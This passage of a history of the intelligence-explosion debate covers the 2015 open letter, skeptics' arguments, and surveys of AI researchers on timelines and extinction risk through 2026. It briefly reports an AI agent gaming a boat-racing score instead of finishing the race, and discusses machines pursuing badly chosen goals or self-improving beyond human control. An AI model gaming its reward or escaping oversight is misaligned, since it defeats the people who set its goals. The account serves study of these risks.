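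The editors' headline named only Hawking, and journalists soon pointed out that he was not an AI researcher. Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, noticed that the standard for dismissing the danger had changed. In 2007, people had told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. When Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates said they believed in it, people replied that real AI experts didn't. Alexander answered with a list of well-known AI researchers who had expressed such views, including Russell, McAllester of the 2009 panel, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from reward. The list also included Shane Legg of DeepMind, who had forecast an AI boom around 2020 followed by a decade of rapid progress. It couldn't show what most researchers thought, but it refuted the claim that only outsiders were worried.

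The conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015 brought the two sides together. Both chairs of the 2009 panel and DeepMind's founders helped organize it. Vinge and Yudkowsky sat on the panel after Selman's talk, and Hanson, Sandberg and Hibbard also attended. The organizers admitted no journalists and forbade participants to repeat what anyone had said. They also phrased the session on the intelligence explosion as a conditional: if one happens, what are the likely outcomes, and what can people do now to improve them?

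An open letter followed within a week. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) listed more than 70 initial signatories, and thousands more people soon signed. According to Ju (2015), Selman and his Cornell colleague Carla Gomes helped write it. The published version, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), lists Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had led the revival of neural networks, as well as Horvitz, Musk and Yudkowsky. The letter is only a few paragraphs long and uses neither "singularity" nor "superintelligence". Its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

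The longer document attached to the letter, which had the same title, discussed the intelligence explosion more openly. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) began with jobs, privacy and driverless cars, and raised the intelligence explosion at the very end, as one topic among many. They quoted the 2009 panel's request for more research on it but left out the panel's proposal to reassure the public. They argued that a "non-negligible" chance of building machines that surpass people at most mental tasks is enough to justify some research now, just as a homeowner buys insurance against a fire that will probably never happen.

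They cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford to show that nobody could confidently call the chance negligible. In 1933 he dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about his own field, but not how often this happens, because people don't retell the stories of experts who correctly dismissed something. The insurance comparison has a similar gap, since insurers know how many houses burn down each year and nobody had such a figure for superintelligence.

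The claim had by then narrowed a long way:

| Source | Claim | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence will end the human era | 2005 to 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Machines will vastly surpass people, who will merge with them and escape death | 2045 |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Superintelligence will come unless something prevents it | Within centuries |
| Bostrom, 2014 | An intelligence explosion may well follow human-level AI and could destroy humanity | A sizable chance of human-level AI by mid-century |
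| The Independent, 2014 | An explosive transition is possible, and too few people study it | None |
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Researchers should make sure that AI does what people want | None |

A person could sign the last of these and reject all the others. LeCun, whom journalists regularly quoted as a skeptic, did more or less that. The signatures are therefore evidence that a kind of research had become respectable, not that the signatories expected a singularity. The narrower claim was also much harder to refute. Vinge's forecast can be proved wrong on 1 January 2031, but the claim that a risk is not negligible has no such date.

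Four days after the letter appeared, Musk announced a $10 million gift for the kind of research it recommended, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call*. That was about five times the combined yearly budgets of the two institutes that GiveWell described. Musk also attracted most of the ridicule. He had said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", which made the comparison with religion easy. *Ultraintelligent Machines* recalls that in 2016 a Washington policy institute gave its annual Luddite Award to people who warned of an AI apocalypse.

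In January 2017 the organizers held a second conference, this time at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. That panel had included no promoters of the singularity, but Sam Harris' *Superintelligence* (2017) records a panel at the second conference with Kurzweil, Chalmers, Bostrom, Selman, Russell and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind.

### The remaining skeptics

Andrew Ng, who had served on the 2009 panel and was then running AI research at Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The problem might arise in some distant century, but people had not landed there yet, and he saw no useful way to work on it. Russell later replied that a better analogy was a plan to move everyone to Mars, on which companies were spending billions though nobody had asked what people would breathe when they arrived.

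Research on the distant problem soon helped with a present one, despite Ng's claim that nobody could do useful work so early. In 2017 Paul Christiano, who had signed the open letter as a graduate student, published an experiment with Legg and others. They wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define as a numerical score. A person therefore watched pairs of short clips, about 900 in all, and picked the better attempt each time. The program learned its goal from these choices. The researchers had developed the method partly out of concern about powerful machines with badly specified goals. Five years later OpenAI used a version of it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT.

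Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, made the fullest use of the comparison with religion. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), he describes a Church of Singularitarians with three dogmas: superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, it may come to dominate humanity, and the present generation must prevent this or make it benign. He sees in these beliefs a fight between good and evil, an urgent deadline and a promise of salvation. He assigns Searle to a rival Church of AItheists, whose members are so irritated by the first church that they deny computers can do anything interesting. He repeated the argument in the Financial Times and in the magazine Aeon in 2016.

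Besides the mockery, he made three arguments. First, he objected to claims that begin with "if". He agreed that we would be in deep trouble if superintelligence appeared, but said the same was true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. Second, he objected to extrapolating growth curves, citing The Economist's joke calculation that if turkeys kept growing as they had since 1929, they would be as big as people in 150 years and bigger than the planet in 6,000. Third, he argued that engineers had no idea how to begin building true AI, partly because they understood so little about the brain.

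The Four Horsemen comparison is a fair answer to anyone who argues only that something is possible, as the four scientists in the Independent nearly did. It is a poor answer to Russell and his co-authors, who could point to companies spending billions on general AI, whereas there was no such evidence for the Horsemen. The turkey comparison counts against Kurzweil's growth curves but not against Bostrom, who had declined to use them. A reply published by The Next Web (2016) nevertheless appealed to the "unrelenting logic of Moore's Law", the argument that the turkey comparison was meant to ridicule.

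A more serious difficulty with Floridi's view is that it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. He held that machines were outperforming people at more and more tasks while remaining no cleverer than a toaster, much as a dishwasher cleans plates without thinking about them. But if designing better machines is one of the tasks a machine can do without understanding, an intelligence explosion doesn't need understanding either. Chalmers had defined intelligence by behavior for this reason. Floridi would have had to argue that machines without understanding can't design better machines, and he didn't. His more modest prediction, that no program would win the gold medal in a well-known version of the Turing test by July 2018, came true.

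Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, attacked the forecasts in a humorous talk in Zagreb in October 2016 and published the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). He doubted that intelligence is a single quantity and that more of it brings proportionally more power. As an example, he said that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, although people do get cats into carriers. He called belief in the singularity "Religion 2.0" and compared AI risk to string theory, as something fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) still recommended the talk.

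Cegłowski explained the reasoning behind the religious comparison unusually clearly. He argued that if people in robes and beads who live in a remote compound present a case you can't refute, you may still reasonably conclude that they are a cult. This is sound advice for someone who can't judge the case on its merits, because clever arguments for false conclusions are common. But it depends on who is making the case, and by 2016 they included a researcher who had written the standard textbook and two former presidents of AAAI. Someone judging by appearances had less reason to dismiss the case than in 1996. Gray (2017), in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, written for Yudkowsky's institute, accordingly considered whether the core idea was right separately from what kind of people believed it.

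Experiments were also more feasible than Cegłowski thought. Two months after his talk, OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game by maximizing its score. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit the same targets. It crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent higher than human players. In 1960, Wiener had imagined a machine that would win on points in this way. The result was evidence about badly chosen goals, but not about whether machines would improve themselves explosively, which nobody could yet test.

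His objection about priorities was stronger. In a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2016), he argued that if trillions of future lives are at stake, it is irrational to work on poverty, malaria or anything else. With a large enough number of lives, even a tiny probability of disaster outweighs every other concern. That is a good reason to distrust arguments that depend on such numbers. Chalmers's case for a hundred researchers doesn't depend on them, since a 1 percent chance of disaster for people already alive would be enough to justify the work.

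Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI and an early signatory of the letter, supplied the reasoning that the 2009 panel had left out. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015) he rejected the idea that enough AI in one place would explode by itself, like a nuclear chain reaction. He argued that a system would have to run experiments on the world, discover useful new structure in the results, design new algorithms, and then give its creations the resources and freedom to repeat the process. He thought the danger lay in the last step, and that people could refuse to allow it. Vinge would have answered that a laboratory that allows the last step gains an advantage over one that doesn't.

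François Chollet, a Google engineer who wrote a widely used neural-network library, made the most substantial case against an intelligence explosion in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body and environment, so nobody can increase it just by improving a brain. He also argued that most human ability is stored outside individual brains, in language, books and tools, and that civilization as a whole learned to build computers over thousands of years. Self-improving systems already exist, he pointed out. Science produces instruments that help scientists do more science, yet in his judgment it progresses at a roughly steady pace while requiring exponentially more effort.

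Yudkowsky replied within days that human brains had taken people from the savanna to the moon, an environment they had not evolved for, while chimpanzees stayed where they were. That answers the first argument fairly well. The argument about science is harder to answer because data supports it. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues calculated that keeping up the pace of Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Their calculation measured an effect Hanson had described in 1998, that each gain gets harder.

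But the same figures can be read the other way. While the required effort rose 18-fold, the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a million-fold. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, their number could have grown much faster than the difficulty of the work. So *k* could be below 1 for human researchers and still be above 1 for machine researchers. Progress would still be limited by whatever doesn't speed up with the researchers, such as building factories and waiting for experiments. In a lecture at Gresham College in London, the language-processing pioneer Yorick Wilks (2019) made a similar point about the limits of speed, saying that a superfast mind might make a fortune in the stock market, but a superfast teacher or diplomat would probably not be a great success.

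## 2012 to 2026: what surveys of AI researchers show

Bart Selman's statement in January 2015 that many AI researchers had changed their minds since 2009 was an impression. The open letter that followed is consistent with his account, but also with researchers having held much the same views all along and only then becoming willing to state them. Surveys can help distinguish these explanations because respondents don't have to sign anything. Nobody asked similar groups the same questions in 2009 and 2015, so whether views changed between those years remains uncertain. A series of surveys with nearly identical questions began in 2016. Over its first seven years, researchers' estimates of the danger hardly changed. The dates they gave stayed the same until 2022, then moved almost two decades closer.

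### Early polls and the 2009 panel

There were a few earlier polls. In 1972 Donald Michie, who ran an AI laboratory in Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Most thought machines would take at least twenty years to reach the level of an adult human. About half considered the risk of an eventual machine takeover negligible, and most of the others considered it substantial. In 2006 the organizers of a Dartmouth College conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of those who answered, 41 percent said in more than fifty years and another 41 percent said never. These polls used different questions and different kinds of respondents, so they don't form a trend.

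Müller and Bostrom ran the first modern poll in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Of the 549 people they invited, 170 (31 percent) responded. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that such a machine would exist, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median answer was 2040 for a 50 percent chance and 2075 for a 90 percent chance. Respondents put the chance that the result would be bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three.

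The largest group, 72 people, had attended conferences on general AI and so already took the subject seriously. Müller and Bostrom also wrote to the hundred most-cited authors in AI, and 29 replied. The median date among those 29 was 2050, and on average they gave an 8 percent chance of an existential catastrophe, the worst outcome on the list.

Those 29 replies are the nearest thing to a check on the AAAI panel of 2009, whose members did not poll their colleagues. The Dartmouth answers suggest that the panel's members were probably typical in thinking that human-level machines were far off. But they also wanted to tell the public about the "overall comfort" of scientists. Most AI researchers may have said the same to a reporter, but there is little evidence that the field was comfortable. Half of Michie's respondents had not been, and three or four years after the panel met, leading researchers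 put the chance of catastrophe at about one in twelve.

Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought that Müller and Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 AAAI sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, an honor reserved for senior researchers. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty fellows answered, or 41 percent:

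| Answer | Share of fellows |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and called the result "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He published it in MIT Technology Review under a headline saying that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat, although he had not asked them about that. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years". Most of Müller and Bostrom's respondents would probably have chosen it too, because they expected human-level machines around 2040 and gave only a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years. The answers to the two polls were therefore nearly compatible, despite the opposite headlines.

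### Four surveys of published authors

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the only long series of these surveys. She and her colleagues write to every author they can reach from leading AI venues. They drew on two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and have drawn on six publication venues since. They define high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also ask separately when all occupations will be fully automatable.

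| Survey | Replies analyzed | Response rate | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | not asked in this form |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

For these dates, each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which the chance reaches 10, 50 and 90 percent. The survey team fits a curve to each person's points, averages the curves and reports the year in which the average passes 50 percent, rather than the middle answer. Different methods can shift the date a little. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), for example, gave 2059 for that year's survey, and the team later used 2060.

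Between 2016 and 2022 the date moved by about a year, although the period included AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the protein results. A different team surveyed researchers in 2019, including 49 who had also answered in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the combined forecast of these 49 seemed to slip from 2062 to 2076, but that individuals' forecasts did not change significantly on average. With a sample of 49, the survey could easily have missed a modest shift, but it is very unlikely to have missed a change of mind among most researchers.

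The date then came forward by thirteen years between the 2022 survey, which took place in the summer before ChatGPT's release, and the next one, in October 2023. The wider range of venues in 2023 might have contributed, but the date for occupations also came forward, by 48 years, and both dates moved again in 2024, when the survey covered the same six venues.

The researchers collected the newest results in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, gives the figures in the last row of the table. It adds that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences used to find participants.

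### Every task and every occupation

An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in all four surveys it is at least half a century later. Slow adoption by employers doesn't explain the gap, because both questions concern what machines could do.

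*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, treats the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey as a framing effect. Question order may explain part of it. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents answered questions about particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon's work will probably find full automation harder to imagine than someone who has read one abstract sentence about "every task".

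The form of the answer has a smaller effect. Some respondents name the year in which the chance reaches 50 percent, while others give the chance within a fixed number of years. The second group's answers consistently imply later dates. Grace's team assigns the two forms at random and combines the answers, which keeps the surveys comparable but doesn't show which form is closer to what people believe.

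The dates in these forecasts therefore deserve little trust. A journalist could have used the 2023 survey to report that researchers expected machines to surpass humans in either 2047 or 2116. The change in dates from one survey to the next is better evidence, since the same distortions affect every survey.

### Explosions and extinctions

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, which included three questions about an intelligence explosion. One presented a numerical version of Good's argument, that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. About half of those asked gave this argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct, and slightly more than half did in 2022 and 2023.

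The researchers were much more cautious when asked what would actually happen. In both 2016 and 2022, their median estimate was a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of matching them. The two answers are compatible, because an argument that something "could" happen within five years is easier to accept than a forecast that it will happen within two. The AAAI panel's skepticism about an intelligence explosion was not a consensus in 2016, and opinion has moved little since.

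Estimates of disaster were just as steady. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)"; in 2019, the median was 2 percent. Optimists as well as pessimists gave such estimates. In 2023, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 68 percent of participants thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

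From 2022 Grace's team also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer to the general version of this question doubled from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, but the average rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can double the median if it brings the share answering 10 percent or more above half. In 2024 that share was 51 percent across all versions of the question.

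A median also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) calculated that the middle 90 percent of the 2023 answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. He then put the same question to 241 AI models, which mostly answered close to 10 percent, probably because they had learned from published work, including these surveys.

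Support for AI safety work rose early. In 2016, 47 percent of respondents wanted researchers to give AI safety a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported a share of 68 percent in the 2019 survey, and in 2024 it was 72 percent. Most of the rise came while researchers were not predicting earlier dates or a greater danger. They had become more willing to support work on a risk that many of them already thought was real. That fits the second account of the open letter better than Selman's, at least for the years after 2016.

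### Who answers, and what they have in mind

Most researchers invited to take these surveys don't respond, and critics suspect that worried researchers are more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that the invitations don't mention risk and that about 95 percent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have replied out of concern, and their median estimate was also 5 percent.

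Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported another complaint, that asking about extinction promotes the idea. People who have barely considered a question are the most likely to take a cue from its wording. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Among those asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million. Grace doubts that asking for a percentage distorts AI researchers' answers this much. She argues that a person who means one in a million and feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, and that those who have thought hardest about the subject give slightly higher figures.

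Grace is more worried about what respondents have in mind. "Extinction or similar disempowerment" also covers a future in which humans survive but permanently lose control of their future, and she thinks many respondents may mean that. Researchers can also give extinction a 5 percent chance without considering it their main concern. In a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3 percent named existential risk first, though the response rate was 4 percent. In Grace's 2024 survey, 83 percent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, and 46 percent about powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

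The surveys are good evidence that some people working on AI were worried by 2016 at the latest, contrary to the common claim that none were. They don't show that the forecasts are reliable, and Grace doesn't claim that they do.

### The panels and polls of 2025 and 2026

AAAI returned to the subject in March 2025 with a report on the future of AI research. Unlike the 2009 panel, this one polled the community, and 475 people answered, most of them academics. Of these, 76 percent said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). About 70 percent opposed halting research on AGI until people could fully control it. The poll included no question about when AGI would arrive, so the respondents' doubts about scaling are compatible with any of the forecasts above.

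In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, staff of AI companies and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The institute asked members what share of the panel would eventually say that progress by 2030 had been slow, moderate or rapid, and it reported the answers as probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that the predicted share of the panel choosing an outcome differs from the probability of that outcome. If everyone is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid", the chance that most of the panel will choose it is zero. The institute corrected its report, as a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records.

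The Forecasting Research Institute's later questions to its panel were better. In April and May 2026 it asked for the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as an affordable commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks of every desk-based occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance at 80 percent and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. Together, those answers imply a chance of roughly 40 percent by 2050. The panel also gave a 75 percent chance of arrival by 2065 if it happens, which implies an overall chance of about 60 percent by then, so the overall chance reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. That is about fifteen years later than the researchers in Grace's survey expected, even though this test leaves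 out physical work. The panel includes many people who don't build AI, and most of its members may not agree that AGI exists until some time after it does.

The institute can also use the panel to track how the same people's views change. Members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is level 8, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. They now give an 11 percent chance to level 10, which is about as close as any survey comes to a question about a singularity.

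In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Studies define catastrophe differently, however. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

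AI models came close to one of the panel's short-range forecasts within weeks. In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had measured 3.1 hours, about double the figure when the survey opened. The experts disagree widely on longer-range questions. In 2025, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent.

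Researchers gave much earlier dates in the most recent poll, which the technology site Cybernews conducted online with 103 of them in the first nine days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22 percent said AGI already exists and another 44 percent expected it within five years, though 52 percent thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. About a quarter thought AI could already speed up its own development with little human help, and nearly two thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that such a system would be a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 percent or higher, and over half wanted to slow or pause work on the most powerful models.

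These percentages are rough because the poll had 103 self-selected respondents. Its definition of AGI, a well-educated person's level across many intellectual tasks, is easier to meet than Grace's. But the poll also asked about superintelligence, in terms close to Etzioni's. In October 2026, 12.7 percent of the researchers expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years, compared with 67.5 percent of the AAAI fellows in 2016.

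## 2023 to 2026: reversals, official attention and the return of the religious comparison

Surveys show that AI researchers moved their forecasts earlier after 2022, but the medians don't reveal their reasons. Some well-known doubters have explained why they changed their minds. Douglas Hofstadter had thought human-level machines were centuries away. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had said centuries or millennia, and Geoffrey Hinton had said decades. In 2023 all three admitted they had been badly wrong about the speed of progress.

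### Hofstadter, Aaronson and Hinton

Hofstadter had been glad to doubt the forecasts. In remarks quoted in Rough Type's *Hofstadter on AI*, he said he preferred "living in a world where computers are still very very stupid" and was happy that AI had so far to go. He thought this view showed more respect for the human mind than Kurzweil's did. A reader's comment on Slashdot (2008) also quotes him as saying that Kurzweil was terrified of his own mortality and that his "desperate hopes seriously cloud his scientific objectivity".

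By 2023 Hofstadter had changed his mind and thought that machines would soon eclipse people. In *Doug Hofstadter*, an interview with the podcast host Amy Jo Kim, he traced his old view to the computers he had programmed around 1960. A single typing error could ruin a program, so he saw AI as the art of making very rigid systems behave fluidly, and he expected it to take hundreds of years. Even after that, he imagined machines approaching the human level from below and never passing it. But machines beat the world chess champion and some of the best Go players, kept improving at translation, and began to answer difficult questions intelligibly. He described the collapse of his core beliefs as traumatic. Part of him expected machines to eclipse people in five years and part of him in twenty, and he said he had no way of knowing.

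In the mid-1960s he had written a program that put random words into grammatical sentences, and he had decided that the sentences meant nothing because the words didn't track anything in the world. A chatbot's words mostly do, so by the same test he now felt obliged to grant them some meaning, and with it some degree of thought. (Searle would reject that step.) It still puzzled him that anything deep could come out of a network whose signals run in only one direction. But a chatbot adds each word it produces to its input and then runs the network again, so the whole process does loop.

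Hofstadter's change of mind was less sudden than it looked. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a forum post that drew attention to the interview, he had voiced such worries in private since at least 2014, while energetically criticizing language models in public. He told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that a singularity was "very possible". Around 1993 he had written an essay asking who "we" would be in 2493, and a few years later he changed the year in its title to 2093. He now wondered whether to change it to 2033.

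Hofstadter has no method for estimating dates, so his guesses are weak evidence about timing, but they are better evidence about motives. Zorpette and others attributed belief in the singularity to the wish to escape death, but Hofstadter, for whom disbelief had been the comfortable view, told Kim that he hated his new conclusion.

Aaronson gave detailed reasons both times. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), he reviewed Kurzweil's book and found it humane and sometimes wise. He wrote that the "Rapture of the Nerds" was compatible with all known laws of physics and might happen if humans lasted long enough. He doubted the date mainly because of his experience in his own field, where people can often state a problem with perfect clarity and still have no idea how to solve it. They learn to ask which easier questions they would have to answer first, and he thought human-level AI had a great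 many of these. He had also studied AI, partly under Bart Selman at Cornell. He wrote that if forced at gunpoint to guess, he would expect "a slog of many more centuries or millennia".

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing his "ignorance of AI's key with a positive knowledge of its difficulty". He pointed out that a few years before the first airplane, flight had still looked fifty years off or impossible.

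Fifteen years later, Aaronson came to nearly the same conclusion in *On being wrong about AI*. In 2009 he had told Yudkowsky that, for all he knew, human-level AI might take thousands of years. He had thought of this as radical uncertainty, but in practice he had used it as a reason to assume that things would stay the same. He had put the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change.

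He also defended his younger self. Yudkowsky had expected someone to discover a revolutionary key to AI, but progress came from making neural networks larger. Kurzweil had come closer, but his dates were so absurdly precise that it seemed no sound method could have produced them. Even in hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle that should have led him to predict the result. Other experts agreed in the comments. Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, wrote that the theory of 2010 had suggested such progress should be impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. The AI researcher Ernie Davis said he had not seen it coming in 2010, 2016 or 2019.

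Aaronson had changed his mind about speed but did not share Yudkowsky's expectation of doom. He put the chance of the classic catastrophe, in which a machine destroys everyone in pursuit of a badly chosen goal, at about 2 percent. He got this figure, half jokingly, by taking the geometric mean of two estimates: 50 percent, which his friends in Yudkowsky's circle might consider sane, and 0.1 percent, which his other friends might consider sane.

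Aaronson (2025), in *The QMA Singularity*, reported his first paper in which AI supplied a key step of the main proof. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, noted that a human mathematician soon improved the construction considerably. By November results were coming too fast for him to follow. *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, a Romanian news report on one of his posts, lists a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's model Claude, and the exact limit on how efficiently computers can multiply matrices. In the same post, as quoted by Freedom Bunker (2026), Aaronson wrote that the week was "very much like I would've always imagined the beginning of an AI singularity".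 He hoped it would "merely" be a singularity for people who work on hard math problems.

In 2008 he had used famous theorems as his example of problems whose difficulty no one can judge before solving them. It is understandable that he was impressed when machines suddenly proved such theorems. The proofs are evidence of how capable machines have become, but a few weeks of astonishing results can't show whether progress will keep accelerating.

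Hinton's reversal attracted the most attention, because neural networks were largely his work. In 2015 he told The New Yorker that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. In May 2023 he left Google and told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. "Obviously, I no longer think that," he said. In 2015 he already doubted that less intelligent beings could control more intelligent ones, so his later alarm came mostly from expecting such machines sooner.

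He gave two reasons in interviews that spring. The first was that a large language model had at most about a trillion connections, against roughly 100 trillion in a human brain, yet GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any one person. He concluded that its method of learning might be better than the brain's. This is doubtful, because GPT-4 was also trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. His second reason, which is stronger, was that many copies of one model can each learn from different material and then share the results by averaging the changes to their connections. People have to explain things to one another in sentences, which is far slower.

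Some later reversals took only weeks. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents were slop and would need another decade. Two months later he tried some new ones and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* reports that in 2026 Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, a prominent skeptic of AI's prospects in research mathematics, conceded a major bet on the subject. Reversals make better stories than steady opinions do, so these cases are weak evidence of how many experts changed their minds. Nobody in this group credited a new argument for the singularity. They changed their minds because machines succeeded at particular things they had expected machines to fail at.

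### Governments, companies and evaluators

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the conferences in Puerto Rico and Asilomar, asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but no leading laboratory did. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The only request in the 2015 open letter was that AI do what people want. The May statement was blunter about the stakes, but it also gave no dates or mechanisms.

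Politicians quickly took up the warning. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated it almost word for word to the European Parliament that September (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue?*, 2026). In November the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where Good and Turing had worked on German codes. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain set up an institute to test such models, and the participants commissioned a scientific report led by Bengio.

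Official enthusiasm did not last everywhere. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill, drafted with help from the Center for AI Safety, that would have required safety testing of the largest models. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US vice president JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. Neither official attention nor the loss of it is evidence about the forecasts, since governments also took Y2K seriously.

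More usefully, the companies and their evaluators turned part of Good's mechanism into a quantity they could estimate. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and the threshold applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up.

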